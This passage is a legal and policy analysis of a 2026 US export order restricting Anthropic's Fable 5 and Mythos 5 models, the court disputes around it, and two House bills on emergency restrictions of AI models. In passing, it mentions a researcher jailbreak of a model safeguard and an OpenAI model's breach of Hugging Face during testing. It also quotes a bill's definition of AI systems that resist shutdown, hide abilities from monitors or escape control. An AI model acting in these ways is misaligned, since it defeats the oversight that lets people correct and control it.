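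The judge also held that the government violated the Fifth Amendment by punishing Anthropic without first letting it respond, since nothing showed that the matter was urgent.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has been more sympathetic to the government in a parallel case about a designation under a different law. In April it refused to pause that designation, although it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). The judges also found that Anthropic had not shown the dispute was stopping it from speaking, according to MeriTalk. At the hearing in May, Anthropic argued that Hegseth had to try less intrusive measures first and could have declined to buy the model (Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

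In September the appeals court upheld the designation two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The California judge had found that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the government has installed it. Both findings could be true, because a company can also influence a model through training and updates. But the two courts gave very different weight to the government's claims. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

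Neither case decided whether the June export order was retaliation, but there are reasons to suspect it was. The administration had punished Anthropic months earlier, officials left rival models alone, and the letter gave no reasons. The law firm Spencer Fane adds that Lutnick addressed the withdrawal letter to Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown instead of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the administration had criticised. The firm takes this as a sign that personal friction had affected the dispute.

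But the government also had a real security case. Amazon's researchers had bypassed a safeguard, and officials suspected that a China-linked group had reached Mythos. A different department issued the order and lifted the controls within 18 days, which would be unusual if the aim were retaliation. Officials also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute with the Pentagon, to limit its release of GPT-5.6 that month.

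The public evidence neither shows that the June order was retaliation nor rules it out. A written finding, dated before the order and backed by tests of rival models, would have settled much of the question. It would have protected Anthropic against an order issued for undisclosed reasons, and the government against a false accusation of retaliation.

### Why no court ruled on the order

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It told a federal court in Washington that the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, and asked the judge to strike it down (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Legion argued, among other things, that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer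 Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. Legion then dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) explains. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not neutral. Legion's lawyer said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

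US federal courts decide only live disputes, so a case that only seeks to lift an order usually becomes moot once the government withdraws it. Thompson Hine reports that the challengers to Trump's 2020 bans on TikTok and WeChat dropped their suits in July and August 2021, after President Biden had revoked the orders. One important difference from the Fable order is that judges had temporarily blocked those bans before they could take full effect.

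Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts can still decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur but always ends too quickly for a ruling. They are also wary of dismissing a case when the government stops doing something only after somebody sues. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back, which would have helped Legion on both points. But a small company whose product works again has little reason to pay for years of litigation over a principle.

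Even a live case would have been hard to win. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

A ban of a few weeks can do serious damage and end before any judge examines it. Officials could repeat such bans, lifting each one as a hearing approached. A drafter can prevent this by letting courts rule on a ban after it has ended, and by letting customers as well as developers request a ruling. Customers need that right because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may prefer to negotiate rather than sue.

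### What *TikTok v. Garland* allows

*TikTok v. Garland* is the Supreme Court's main recent ruling on banning a popular technology for security reasons. In January 2025, the Court upheld a law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market. TikTok and some of its users had argued that the law violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The outcome depended heavily on how closely the judges examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way to serve it. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, because one of Congress's reasons, stopping China from collecting Americans'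 data, had nothing to do with what people said on the app. The appeals court had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

The government didn't have to prove that China had already misused the data. The justices gave substantial weight to the judgment of Congress and the executive about what China might do, and stressed that their ruling was narrow. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed the Court's refusal to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers had not been allowed to see.

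The government could use the ruling to defend a ban on an AI model. A ban aimed at a model's ability to break into computers concerns what the model does, so a court might well apply intermediate scrutiny. Officials could then justify the ban with a reasonable prediction of harm, without waiting for an attack.

The ruling is less helpful if officials object to the content of a model's answers. Banning a model because it gives instructions for growing a pathogen would be a restriction based on subject, and courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out a subject. The government would have a compelling interest in preventing a biological attack, but it would still have to explain why blocking those answers alone wasn't enough. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers count as speech, or whose speech they would be.

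Foreign ownership was central to the TikTok case, but Anthropic is an American company with full First Amendment rights. Congress had also debated TikTok for years, passed a law and given ByteDance 270 days to sell. The judges deferred to a judgment that two branches of government had explained at length. In June 2026, one department restricted Fable 5 within a day of hearing about the jailbreak and gave no reasons, so a court would have had far less to defer to. The California judge made a similar point in the Pentagon case, writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

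### The emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a named model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

The finding must be in writing and give the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published testing methods that are relevant to the risk, the department must also apply them and attach the results. But Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the tests. Congress should require the Secretary to publish them.

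An order must name the developer and the model, describe the danger with reasonable precision and list the restrictions. It must also set a timetable for compliance, state what would end the order and describe any repair that would remove the danger. Under these requirements, the House members would have had answers to several of their questions on the first day.

In an emergency, the Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view and without a technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice first, with a chance to respond and fix the problem. The bill sets no minimum time for this, so the 90 minutes that Anthropic says it had might qualify. If the danger were too urgent for notice and a response, the Secretary would have to explain why in writing and give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem promptly afterwards.

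The table shows the latest dates that would have applied if Commerce had served a provisional order on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic had waited as long as possible to ask for a hearing.

| Step | Time limit in the bill | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Congress receives the order | 3 days | 15 June |
| Anthropic asks for a hearing | 10 days | 22 June |
| The Secretary holds the hearing and decides | 30 days after the request | 22 July |
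| The provisional order lapses | 45 days after service | 27 July |
| A final order issued on 26 July lapses | 90 days after issue | 24 October |

The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but every renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point. Officials who want to continue the ban would therefore have to show that the danger still exists. After six months, for example, they would have to consider whether a free open-weight model could do the same thing as the banned model.

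The Secretary would also have to lift the ban early if the developer met the stated conditions or the danger passed, and would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If the June order had set how often Anthropic had to block Amazon's technique, Anthropic could have trained its classifier to meet that rate, submitted the results and demanded an answer within 14 days.

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence", a term the bill doesn't define, supports the order, and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill also lets the Secretary appoint the hearing officer, so the department would be judging its own decision. The duty to share information has no exception for classified material, which might tempt officials to leave out their best evidence. Letting lawyers with security clearance review that material for the developer would solve this.

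### The gap in court review

The worst flaw in section 8 is that no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accepted that the law was constitutional but claimed the Secretary had used it to punish criticism might not qualify.

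The Secretary could therefore ban a model for up to 45 days and let the order lapse without a judge ever reviewing it. The June order lasted 18 days. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but officials could still time a single order to spoil a competitor's launch.

Letting a developer challenge a provisional order in court as soon as it receives one, with a ruling due within about 14 days, would catch an order with no evidence behind it. The argument for keeping judges out at first is that a court that suspended an order by mistake could expose the public to an attack, and few judges can assess a jailbreak overnight. Keeping the order in force until the ruling would address these concerns and preserve the emergency power.

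The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The judge could block the order if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges can often pause a government decision when the challenger will probably win, but this bill would allow a pause only after the judge had found the order unlawful. That could keep a model offline for months while the court reviewed the evidence.

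Anyone bound by the order who broke it could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting as long as the June order could lead to a fine of up to $180 million. A person who broke it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed on that ground by other means. This clause is meant to prevent another improvised export order, but officials could avoid it by giving a different reason. The June letter cited foreign military intelligence without explanation, so Commerce could argue that the same letter would still be lawful. The clause should apply whenever an order's practical effect is to take a model off the American market, whatever reason officials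 give.

### How the AI Kill Switch Act differs

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) mainly covers AI systems that get out of control. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". Such an incident occurs when a system interferes with a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from a monitor, or escapes control, or when its unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count.

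| | June 2026 order | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use, among other grounds | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident that has already happened |
| Reasons given to the developer | None | Preliminary basis, then a full written finding | Not specified |
| Internal review | None promised | Decision within 30 days of a request | Decision within 5 days, and silence counts as refusal |
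| Court review | No special route | After a final order | On a petition within 60 days of the order |
| End date | None | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None |
| Maximum civil fine for breaking the order | Set by export law | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act would give developers a faster route to court. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and it could petition the appeals court in Washington without waiting for a second, final order. Officials would have to choose a response proportionate to the incident, and the company would have to tell its users about the order where practicable. Legion would at least have learned officially what was happening. But the bill has no expiry date and doesn't say when the Secretary must lift an order, so a shutdown could continue after the danger has passed.

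Sponsors of the AI kill switch bill present it as a response to two events of summer 2026. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and also cites an OpenAI model's breach of Hugging Face. But the bill might not have covered either case. In the first case, Amazon's jailbreak came from researchers and caused no known harm. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test of a model OpenAI had not released.

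The revenue test could also exempt the newest and most capable models. The bill applies to companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. Unless regulators treat each new model as part of an older product, a new model would be exempt until at least the January after its release.

The two bills also conflict. The FRONTIER Act would override any other power to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the other law expressly refers to section 8. The Kill Switch Act does not. If Congress passed both as introduced, a developer that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue that it was unenforceable. The department would reply that it was responding to a past incident, and a dangerous system would be running while they argued.

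Neither bill was law at the end of November 2026. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors were revising it. According to a summary that Representative Lori Trahan released on 19 November, the revised bill would let states keep laws that protect people better than the federal one, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed. Bills that don't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lieu will then have more influence over what the House considers, because his party will control the chamber and has elected him to its fourth-highest post.

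### Whether the government should have this power at all

Some opponents would object to even a well-drafted emergency power. Their best evidence is the Pentagon dispute, in which a federal judge found that senior officials had used security law to make an example of a critic. A statute made for banning AI models would make it easier for such officials to do this, and judges would be more reluctant to interfere because Congress had approved it. Companies might also stop criticising the government even if no ban were ever ordered. On this view, prosecuting attackers and making developers pay for harm they cause would be safer than letting a minister decide which models the public may use.

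Those remedies, however, work slowly and only after somebody has been hurt. A fine can't undo an attack on a hospital, and a bankrupt developer can't pay for the damage from an epidemic. More importantly, the government already restricts models without a suitable statute. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the House hearing that developers had learned BIS could restrict their models if they bypassed the voluntary process in the president's June order. The possibility of an export ban makes that process not very voluntary.

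Spencer Fane makes this argument about the June order. Representative Gregory Meeks objected at the same hearing that officials increasingly make major policy in private letters to single companies. An informal request is even harder to contest than a letter. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, it had no order to appeal, no finding to dispute and no date when the restriction would end. Other developers couldn't learn from the case what officials would ask of them.

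Kessler doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". Informal pressure does have advantages. It is quick, officials can adjust a request as they learn more, and it can do less damage than a formal ban, as GPT-5.6's short delay showed. But it works best for large companies with staff in Washington and good relations with the administration, and it gives no protection to a company in the middle of a political dispute.

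An emergency power also differs from licensing. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission for every release, and a slow or hostile official can block one by doing nothing. Under section 8, the developer may release its model unless the Secretary makes a finding against it, and the ban ends if the Secretary does nothing, so the government bears the consequences of delay. This arrangement is better for hosted models because officials can still act after the release. Open-weight models need a short waiting period first, after which the developer may publish unless officials have objected.

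A narrow statute is therefore better than the present situation, but only if it replaces informal pressure. Otherwise, the Secretary could ask a developer to hold back a model, mention section 8 and never issue an order that a court could review. Congress could prevent this by requiring officials to record every request to delay or limit a release, report it to the relevant committees within days and publish it within a few months. If a developer has followed a request for more than 30 days, the request should lapse unless the Secretary replaces it with a formal order that gives reasons and that the developer can challenge in court.
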